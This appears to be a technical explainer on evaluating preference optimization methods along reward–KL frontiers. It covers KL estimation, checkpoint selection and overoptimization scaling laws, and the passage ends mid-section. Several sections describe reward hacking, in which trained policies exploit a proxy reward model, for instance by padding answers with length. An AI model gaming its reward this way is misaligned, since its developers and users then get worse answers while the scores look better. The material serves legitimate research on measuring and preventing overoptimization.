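# Comparing preference optimization methods along reward–KL frontiers instead of single checkpoints

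## What does preference optimization do, and why does quality rise and then fall?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can write fluent text. For much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear summary or a considerate tone, nobody can write down the one correct answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against that reward model.

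### From preference pairs to a reward model

The first step is normally supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Later training starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, which developers use to measure how far training has moved the model. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

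In the second step developers sample two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response together make a preference pair. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

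P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a reward of 3 means little by itself.

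### Expected reward minus β times KL

The third step changes the policy π so as to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, and the setting β fixes its price. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, draw a response from the current policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes that response than the reference does, and average over many draws:

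KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two models give identical distributions, and otherwise positive.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. If training raises the probability of A to 0.8, the log-ratio is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for A and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for B. The average log-ratio, weighted by the policy's new probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats. With β at 0.5, the sums for four possible policies are as follows.

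| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The best policy doesn't always answer A, because at this β the last gains in reward are smaller than the KL penalty they add. In general, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4 for A and 1 for B, so A's probability is 0.88. Raising β to 2 would lower A's probability to 0.62, while lowering β to 0.1 would reduce B's probability to almost zero.

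KL depends heavily on what the reference policy already considered likely. If the reference had given A a probability of only 0.01, a policy that always answered A would have a KL of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats instead of 0.69. Practitioners often say "KL distance", but Lambert notes that KL is not a true distance. One reason is that the order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the 0.8 example gives 0.22 nats instead of 0.19.

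The reward model learned from responses from the starting model or a similar one, so its scores are most trustworthy for that kind of text. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy near such text and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

### The methods that compete

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for the third step. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, while keeping each update small. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits the critic, which roughly halves the time and memory needed, according to Murphy (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning*. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and scores each by how many standard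 deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

PPO and GRPO are online methods, which sample new responses throughout training. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. For each prompt, it generates n responses from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest reward score.

Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward. The answer is β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from another's, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. The policy can therefore stand in for the reward model, and developers can train it on the pairs directly. Write m for the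 margin:

m = β · [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response]

DPO minimizes −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows, but more and more slowly. Identity preference optimization (IPO) minimizes (m − 1)², so it also penalizes margins above 1. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) leaves the reference policy out of its loss. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and trains the policy to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a set amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) calls DPO, IPO and similar methods direct alignment algorithms.

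The words "online" and "offline" have a second meaning in the literature. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a method online if developers collect new preferences during training, and offline if they don't. By that definition, PPO against a frozen reward model is offline, even though every response it learns from is newly generated.

### Why the reward is only a proxy

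Developers want to improve true quality, roughly what people would think of the responses if they could read them all. Training instead raises a proxy reward, the score given by a network trained on a limited number of choices by a limited number of people. Because human judgement is expensive, many experiments replace it with a reward model much larger than the proxy. This "gold" model labels the pairs from which the proxy learns, and researchers can query it as often as they like to track quality within the experiment.

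When a policy is trained to increase a proxy reward, that reward nearly always goes up. True quality rises with it for a while and then often begins to fall. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and many others call this pattern overoptimization. Quality rises at first because the policy still writes the kind of text that people compared, and on such text a higher score usually means a better answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the later fall to strong optimization moving the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score.

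Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues separate two causes that this account combines. The first is that the reward model must extrapolate when it scores answers unlike its training data, and the policy learns to produce answers whose scores are too high. The second is that the reward model can learn, from its training data, to reward a feature that was common in preferred answers but didn't make them good. The KL term helps mainly with the first. The second can mislead the policy even at a small KL if the reference model already produces the feature fairly often.

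Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Lambert points out that an overoptimized policy has actually become better at earning the proxy reward. Measuring the same reward on new prompts may therefore not reveal the problem, because the reward no longer matches what people want.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that quality rises and then falls in the same way with direct alignment algorithms, which use no separate reward model because the proxy is implicit in the policy.

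### Longer answers that are not better

Length is the most familiar example. People comparing two answers often favour the longer one, sometimes because it contains more of what they need and sometimes because it looks thorough. Suppose the labelled answers run from 100 to 300 words and the longer one usually wins. A reward model can learn that longer is better and be right about most of the pairs. A policy whose answers grow from 100 words to 300 may well improve. But the data contain no 2,000-word answers, and a reward model that extends the trend to that length will keep giving higher scores for padding.

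Length can account for much of an apparent gain. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which rewarding only length reproduced most of the improvement of RLHF over supervised fine-tuning.

In a recent example, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*) trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO against a learned reward model. They tested the models on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects statistically for length, and on Arena-Hard with no correction. In both benchmarks, another language model judges the answers.

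| Model and benchmark | Score before | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | 40.1 | 33.9 | 737 | 1,993 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | 50.2 | 53.5 | 778 | 1,670 |
| 4B, Arena-Hard (uncorrected) | 66.6 | 85.8 | 1,139 | 2,374 |
| 8B, Arena-Hard (uncorrected) | 77.2 | 90.6 | 1,171 | 2,343 |

Answers at least doubled in length in every case. The smaller model's length-corrected score fell by six points while its uncorrected score rose by nineteen. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole discrepancy, and the larger model improved on both. Still, when Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for long answers and otherwise trained the 4B model the same way, its AlpacaEval score rose to 44.1 at 859 tokens, which suggests that training toward longer answers caused much of the drop.

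The table shows only the start and end of each run, so the 4B model may have been better than its starting point at some moment in between. If it was, a developer who stopped training then would have reported a different result for the same method.

### Which checkpoint to report

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in a training run. A run may consist of hundreds or thousands of small updates, and developers save copies periodically. When they write up a method, they usually report a single checkpoint, which they choose by one of three rules.

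The simplest way to choose a checkpoint is to use the last one. This takes no extra work, but the planned schedule or computing budget determines when a run ends, and quality may have peaked long before then.

A second rule is to take the checkpoint that does best on some score. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared the starting model and five checkpoints on a development set, chose the one from step 100, and only then ran the final test on separate data. The result depends on the score. Choosing by training reward takes little computation but favours checkpoints that have exploited the proxy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* that choosing by held-out data requires suitable data and extra computation. Even when the model hasn't exploited the score, the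 right score depends on what the model is for. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 passed over the checkpoints that did best on chat benchmarks and released one with stronger mathematics, coding and reasoning.

The third rule gives every method the same number of steps, but a step moves some policies much further than others. Coste and colleagues trained with PPO for 3,000 steps, except with their largest reward models, where they used 6,000 because the policy changed more slowly.

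None of these rules for choosing a checkpoint is reliably the best. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems with GRPO and saved ten checkpoints per run. For one model, Falcon3-1B, the last checkpoint got 4.8% correct on one test, compared with 2.9% for the checkpoint chosen by training reward and 3.6% for the one chosen by validation reward. On another test, the last checkpoint got 17.5%, compared with 18.5% and 18.2%. These differences were about as large as the variation between three repeats of the same run.

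A paper that proposes a new preference optimization method typically compares one such checkpoint with one from each older method and ranks the method with the highest score as the best. If quality rises and then falls during training, what can we conclude about the methods from one checkpoint of each?

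## What is a reward–KL frontier, and how is one drawn?

A reward–KL frontier is a curve showing the best quality a method reaches at each KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose one method's final checkpoint is at 4 nats and another's is at 12. Their scores may differ only because the two runs stopped at different points on similar curves. With both full curves, a reader can compare the methods at the same KL, anywhere from 4 to 12 nats.

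### The highest possible reward at each KL

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, states the underlying problem as one of a limited budget: among all policies whose KL, averaged over prompts, is at most K, find the one with the highest expected reward. Write F(K) for that reward. The solution has the same form as the optimal policy for the penalized objective:

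π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Each β gives one policy, with one KL and one expected reward. Lowering β from a very large value towards zero traces the whole curve, which starts at the reference policy.

With KL on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, no policy can lie above this curve. Because π_β maximizes reward − β · KL, every policy lies on or below the line of slope β through the point for π_β. So a policy with the same KL or less can't have a higher reward. The line touches F at that point, so the slope of F there is β. A smaller β gives a flatter line that touches further to the right. The curve is therefore concave, and each extra nat of KL adds less reward than the one before.

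The earlier example with two responses illustrates the slope. A β of 0.72 gives the better response a probability of 0.80, and a β of 0.5 gives it 0.88. From the first policy to the second, reward rises by 0.081 and KL by 0.135 nats, a slope of 0.60, which lies between the two values of β. The curve stops rising at 0.69 nats, where the policy always gives the better response.

The slope also shows that β is measured in reward per nat. If every reward score doubles, β must double too to keep the optimal policy the same.

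### Why many plots use the square root of KL

Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(r/β) and rescaling it moves the whole curve up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged, so the average reward rises by σ²/β. The KL between the shifted curve and the original is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β, and counting reward from the reference policy's average, gives

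F(K) = σ√(2K)

With σ = 1, a KL of 2 nats allows a gain of 2, and a KL of 8 nats allows a gain of 4, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. A gain of 4 is very large, since only about one in 32,000 of the reference policy's own responses would score that high. Plotting √KL on the horizontal axis turns this ideal curve into a straight line and spreads out the crowded points near zero.

Mroueh proves that σ√(2K) is also an upper limit for every policy, however it was trained, provided the rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the tails are heavier, meaning the reference policy produces exceptional responses more often, the limit gains an extra term proportional to K.

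Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula for the optimal policy's gain that holds for any distribution of rewards:

gain = β · [KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β)]

The bracketed term is the sum of the KLs in both directions, known as the Jeffreys divergence. In the example with two responses and β = 0.5, the two KLs are 0.33 and 0.43 nats, so the gain is 0.5 × (0.33 + 0.43) = 0.38, which takes the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as disproving the square-root rule. The rule does fail in general, but it holds when rewards are normal, because both KLs then equal K and the formula reduces to σ√(2K).

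### Estimating the ideal curve without training

Researchers can estimate F from the reference policy alone. They sample many responses to a prompt, then give each a score r and a weight e^(r/β). The weighted average of the scores estimates the reward of π_β. To estimate the KL of π_β from the reference, they divide that weighted average by β and subtract the logarithm of the average weight. Repeating the calculation for many values of β gives the curve.

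In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this approach to check PPO. Their 124-million-parameter model wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. After two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well below the estimated optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

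Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving safe answers to harmful prompts. They sampled 10,000 responses per prompt and varied β from 0.01 to 10. Even the best PPO and GRPO runs from an extensive search over settings stayed far below the ideal curve at every KL tested, while best-of-n sampling was on or near the curve. They attribute the gap to a structural limitation of current reinforcement-learning methods. Ziegler and colleagues' result suggests that too little training can also produce such a gap.

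Mroueh shows that the KL of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, with equality when ties between scores are impossible. For normally distributed rewards with σ = 1, we can calculate how close best-of-n comes to the optimum.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Ideal gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

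Best-of-n obtains between 91% and 95% of the ideal gain in every row. Estimation from reference samples fails in the last row, where the true optimum at 8 nats is 4. The best of 10,000 samples typically scores about 3.85, and no weighting of the samples can average higher than their maximum. Accordingly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimates converged slowly at small β, and Ziegler and colleagues could not extend their ideal curve to the highest KLs that PPO reached.

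### Three curves that share a name

Papers use the word "frontier" for three different curves.

The ideal frontier, F(K), is the highest average value of the trained reward that any policy could achieve with a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy. It depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on the training method, and it never falls as K increases.

A training path joins the checkpoints of one run. Quality can fall along the path, even when measured by the reward that the run is supposed to raise. KL doesn't always grow with the number of steps, so the path can also turn back and pass the same KL twice, with a different quality each time. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, shows a GRPO run with no KL penalty in which KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept rising.

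The reward–KL frontier of a method is the best true quality it reaches at each KL, across all its runs, settings and checkpoints. The frontier may fall at high KL if every policy the method found there is worse than the best ones it found at lower KL. Some plots instead show the best quality at any KL up to K, which hides overoptimization because that curve can't fall.

True quality could fall even if the proxy reward were optimized perfectly. Mroueh considers a proxy that overestimates the gold reward more and more as the policy moves away from the reference. If the optimal policies for the proxy and gold rewards have about the same KL, Mroueh's upper bound on the gold gain becomes σ√(2K) − δK, where K is the KL and δ describes how fast the overestimate grows. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound peaks at 1 when the KL is 2 nats and returns to zero at 8 nats, where the proxy gain could be as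 high as 4.

Random error in the proxy alone doesn't cause this fall. If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with a positive correlation, the gold reward keeps rising along the proxy's ideal frontier, only more slowly. The gold reward falls only if the two scores are related differently among the responses with the highest proxy scores.

### Filling the gaps between checkpoints

There may be no measured checkpoint at the KL where we want to compare two methods. Mixing two checkpoints gives points between them. Before each response, one of the two is chosen at random and used to generate the whole response. The average reward of this mixture is exactly the average of the two checkpoints' rewards, weighted by how often each is chosen.

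The mixture's KL is at most the weighted average of the two checkpoints' KLs. If each response were labeled with the checkpoint that wrote it, the KL between the labeled responses and the reference policy would be exactly this average. Removing the labels cannot increase the KL, because it cannot make the mixture easier to distinguish from the reference policy. In the example with two responses, a policy that always answers A and one that always answers B each have a KL of 0.69 nats, but choosing between them with a fair coin reproduces the reference policy, so the mixture's KL is zero.

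Suppose one method has a checkpoint at a KL of 2 nats that wins 55% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and another at 8 nats that wins 65%. Choosing between the two checkpoints with equal probability for each response wins 60%. The KL of this mixture is at most 5 nats, the average of the two, and at least 4.31, because an even mixture can lower the average by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a rival method's only checkpoint at 5 nats wins 58%, the rival is behind at that KL, even though the first method has no checkpoint there.

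The reward at any point on a straight line between two checkpoints is therefore attainable at that point's KL or less. Joining the highest points in this way gives the concave hull, the lowest concave curve that has no measured point above it. The same argument gives a second proof that F is concave.

The mixture needs both checkpoints in memory, and the argument applies only to measures that are averages over responses, such as mean reward or win rate against a fixed opponent. The hull is also biased upward, since it follows the highest measured points, and some of those are high because the sampled responses happened to score well. Scoring the corner points again on new prompts removes most of that bias.

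### Drawing a frontier from training runs

The procedure for each method is as follows.

1. Train several runs with different values of the setting that controls distance from the reference policy, usually β or a target KL. Choose the values so that all methods cover the same range of KL.
2. Save checkpoints throughout each run, often enough that neighbouring ones have similar KLs.
3. Have every checkpoint generate new responses to the same held-out prompts, at the same sampling temperature and with the same length limit.
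4. Estimate KL by averaging the log-ratio of policy to reference probability over these responses.
5. Score the responses for true quality, using a gold reward model, people or a judge model.
6. Plot each checkpoint as a point, join the points of each run to show its training path, and mark the best quality in each narrow band of KL. These best points form the envelope.

Rafailov and colleagues drew the frontier in their DPO paper in much this way, from 22 runs that they evaluated every 100 steps.

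Sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, matters in the third and fourth steps. If responses are sampled at a lower temperature, log-probabilities computed at the standard temperature of 1 belong to a different distribution from the one that produced the text. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this mismatch by building the temperature into the initial language model before training, so that sampling and the KL calculation used the same distribution.

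The number of checkpoints affects the last step because the best of fifty noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of ten. A method with more runs therefore tends to have a higher envelope, even if it is no better.

### Steering a run to a chosen KL

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let the training program adjust β to reach it:

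e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 8 nats and the current KL is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double. When KL is below the target, β shrinks, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training for descriptive text and 10 when training for positive sentiment, but kept β fixed for summarization.

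This controller reduces one source of unfairness between runs, but a run that settles at its target KL mainly measures quality at that KL. Drawing a curve still requires runs with several targets, or checkpoints saved during a run. The controller may also react too late. In a PPO experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to drop partway through a run with adaptive control. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the KL penalty outweighed the reward.

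According to Lambert, most developers have since returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models or agents have no KL penalty. Researchers can still measure KL at every checkpoint of a run without a penalty, so they can plot its training path as before. They have to vary something other than β, such as the learning rate or the length of training, to get policies at different distances.

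### Totals per response and averages per token

A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The KL of a whole response is therefore the expected sum of the differences between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for each token, including the end-of-response token. Some training programs record the average per token instead of the sum, and the two measures can rank policies differently.

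| Policy | Tokens per response | KL per token (nats) | KL per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Long answers | 400 | 0.03 | 12 |

The policy with long answers is closer to the reference by average KL per token but further from it by total KL. The derivation of the ideal frontier uses the total, so a frontier with the average on its horizontal axis lacks the guarantees above. The difference matters most when training lengthens the responses, as it often does. If responses are cut off at a maximum length, the total leaves out the KL from whatever the policy would have written afterwards. Some papers report KL in bits instead of nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

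### Noise in the estimate

The average log-ratio over sampled responses is an estimator of the KL known as k1. It is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. But the log-ratio u of a single response is often negative, and the estimate is often negative too when there are few samples, even though the true KL never is.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this estimator with two alternatives that are never negative: k2 = u²/2, and k3 = e^(−u) − 1 + u, which is also unbiased. The tests used pairs of normal distributions with a known KL. The table gives each estimator's bias and single-sample standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

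| Estimator | Bias at KL 0.005 | Standard deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Standard deviation at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005, an average of 1,000 samples has a typical error of 63% with k1 and 4.5% with k3. At 0.5, the errors are 6% and 5%, so k3 has little advantage. Frontier plots often extend to 8 nats or more. If Schulman's example is extended to 8 nats, the standard deviation of a single sample is 4 nats with k1 and about 3,000 with k3, because e^(−u) is enormous for a few samples that are far more likely under the reference policy than under the policy. For whole responses far from the reference, k1, the plain log-ratio, is the better choice. Many programs instead apply k3 to each token and add up the results, which keeps most values small, but a single unusual token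 can still have a huge effect on the total.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose an estimator that is never noisier than k1. The policy still samples responses, but at each position the program computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. The sum over positions is an unbiased estimate. In tests on GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, the new estimator gave the most stable estimates of the methods compared. Schulman's k3 didn't reliably reduce the noise and in some cases had unbounded variance.

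Calculating the KL exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, and storing those probabilities for a long run takes a lot of space. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) lists substitutes that need less storage for a related problem, measuring the difference between the copy of a model that generates text and the copy in training. One keeps only the most probable tokens and treats the rest as a single token. Merging tokens can lower a KL but never raise it, so this substitute tends to underestimate the KL. Storage is less of a problem for a frontier plot, because a few thousand test responses per checkpoint are enough and the program can discard each distribution once it has computed the KL.

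All these estimators need text sampled from the current policy. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on tokens from any other source estimates neither direction of KL. This mistake is easy to make with DPO and other offline methods because their training programs already compute log-ratios for the responses in the preference dataset. Those log-ratios measure how training has changed the probability of the dataset's responses, not how far the current policy's behaviour is from the reference.

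### Why β can't replace a measured KL

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can penalize KL incorrectly even when the estimate of KL is unbiased, because the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, can still be biased. The result depends on where the estimate is used. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding k1 directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β. Adding k3 to the loss, as GRPO commonly does, gives a gradient that is nonzero but still biased.

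Part of the reason is that each token changes the context for all later ones. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that a penalty computed separately for each token misses this effect and gives at best part of the gradient for the whole response.

These differences affected training when Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Runs with k1 in the loss were unstable at several values of β, and runs with k3 in the reward collapsed. Runs with k1 in the reward were stable and produced better models. Two programs can therefore both use β = 0.1 and constrain the policy to very different degrees, even with the same reward and algorithm, so a checkpoint's position on the horizontal axis has to be estimated from its own samples.

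## How can the stopping point decide which method looks better?

Suppose one method improves a model quickly and then damages it, while another improves it slowly but for longer. The fast method will look better after a short run and worse after a long one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how soon true quality peaks and how steeply it falls afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurements of that rise and fall.

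### Gold reward as a function of KL

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold reward.

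They shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averaged 0 and scaled them to a variance of 1. If d is the square root of KL and log is the natural logarithm, the average gold reward R closely followed these formulas:

PPO: R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − βd)

The coefficient α mainly sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the decline counteracts that rise. Both come from fitting the formula to measured scores. The literature also uses β for the strength of regularization, which is a different quantity. Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty, so their regularization β was zero. Gao and colleagues tested penalties separately and found that they made runs settle at a lower KL without improving the gold reward at a given KL.

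Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-n using results up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), but it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it exceeds Mroueh's upper limit of √(2K) for normally distributed rewards whenever KL is below 0.19 nats. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but Gao and colleagues found that the formula then extrapolated much worse to high KL.

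The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer by proxy score was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

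### Where the peak falls

The slope of the PPO curve is α − β − β log d. It falls steadily as d grows and reaches zero at the peak:

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The KL at the peak is the square of d*. Substituting d* into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R(d*) = β · d*

The position of the peak depends only on the ratio of α to β. Doubling both coefficients doubles the gold reward at every KL but leaves the peak at the same KL.

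If training stops at distance d instead of d*, the gold reward is x(1 − log x) times its peak, where x = d/d*. This holds for any values of α and β.

| d relative to the peak | KL relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping slightly too early or too late loses little of the gain. For larger errors, overshooting is worse: stopping at twice the peak's d loses 39% of the gain, while stopping at half loses 15%. In PPO runs without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run of twice the ideal length would therefore lose about 39% of its gain, and a run of 2.7 times the ideal length would end no better than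 it began.

The best stopping point depends on the reward model. In the PPO runs, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β was smaller for larger proxies, so larger proxies had higher peaks, at larger KL. Policy size made little difference to where the peak occurred. The 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, although its reward improved less.

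### Two methods whose curves cross

In a comparison with invented coefficients, method A has α = 1.0 and β = 0.5, and method B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.3. Quality rises faster with A at first but also starts to decline sooner.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward of A | Gold reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 1.59 |

To find where the curves cross, set the two formulas equal and solve for log d:

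log d = (α_A − α_B) / (β_A − β_B) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1

So d is e, about 2.72, and KL is about 7.4 nats. With these numbers, A also happens to peak at that KL. B peaks at 28 nats, where its gold reward is barely higher than at 25.

Now suppose √KL grows by 1 every 1,000 steps with both methods, and the proxy reward rises throughout. Researchers comparing A with B could report any of these results.

| Checkpoint reported for each method | A | B | Apparent winner |
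|---|---|---|---|
| Last, after 2,000 steps | 1.31 | 1.18 | A |
| Last, after 5,000 steps | 0.98 | 1.59 | B |
| Highest proxy reward in 5,000 steps | 0.98 | 1.59 | B |
| Highest gold reward in 2,000 steps | 1.31 | 1.18 | A |
| Highest gold reward in 5,000 steps | 1.36 | 1.59 | B |
| Last, after 4,000 steps, if √KL grows half as fast with B | 1.23 | 1.18 | A |

Choosing a checkpoint by proxy reward gives the same result as taking the last one, because proxy reward is highest at the end of the run. Choosing by gold reward avoids A's decline and so reduces B's lead after 5,000 steps from 0.61 to 0.23. But no selection rule can find a peak that comes after the run ends, so A still appears better when the runs stop at 2,000 steps.

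The last row shows the trouble with giving both methods the same number of steps. If √KL grows equally fast with both, B leads 1.54 to 1.23 after 4,000 steps. If it grows half as fast with B, B has reached only 4 nats when A is at 16, and A leads narrowly even though it is well past its peak.

With both curves, we could say that A is better for a developer who wants to stay within 7 nats of the starting model, and B is better for one willing to go further. We couldn't conclude either from a single checkpoint of each method.

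Two curves of this form cross above 1 nat only if the method with the higher α also has the higher β. If two methods have the same α, the one with the lower β leads at every KL above 1 nat, and the stopping point affects only the size of its lead. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models of different sizes are close to this case. For example, with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the gold reward by 0.14 at 4 nats and by 0.80 at 25. A paper that compared the two reward models only at 4 nats would rank them correctly but make the better one look like a minor improvement.

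PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to produce a similar change in gold reward, so two methods at the same KL may not have optimized the proxy reward equally hard.

### Peaks within the first epoch

In their 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which becomes zero once the margin m between the preferred and rejected responses reaches 1. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven regularization strengths for each method. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs, and they evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final one. To measure true quality, they had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

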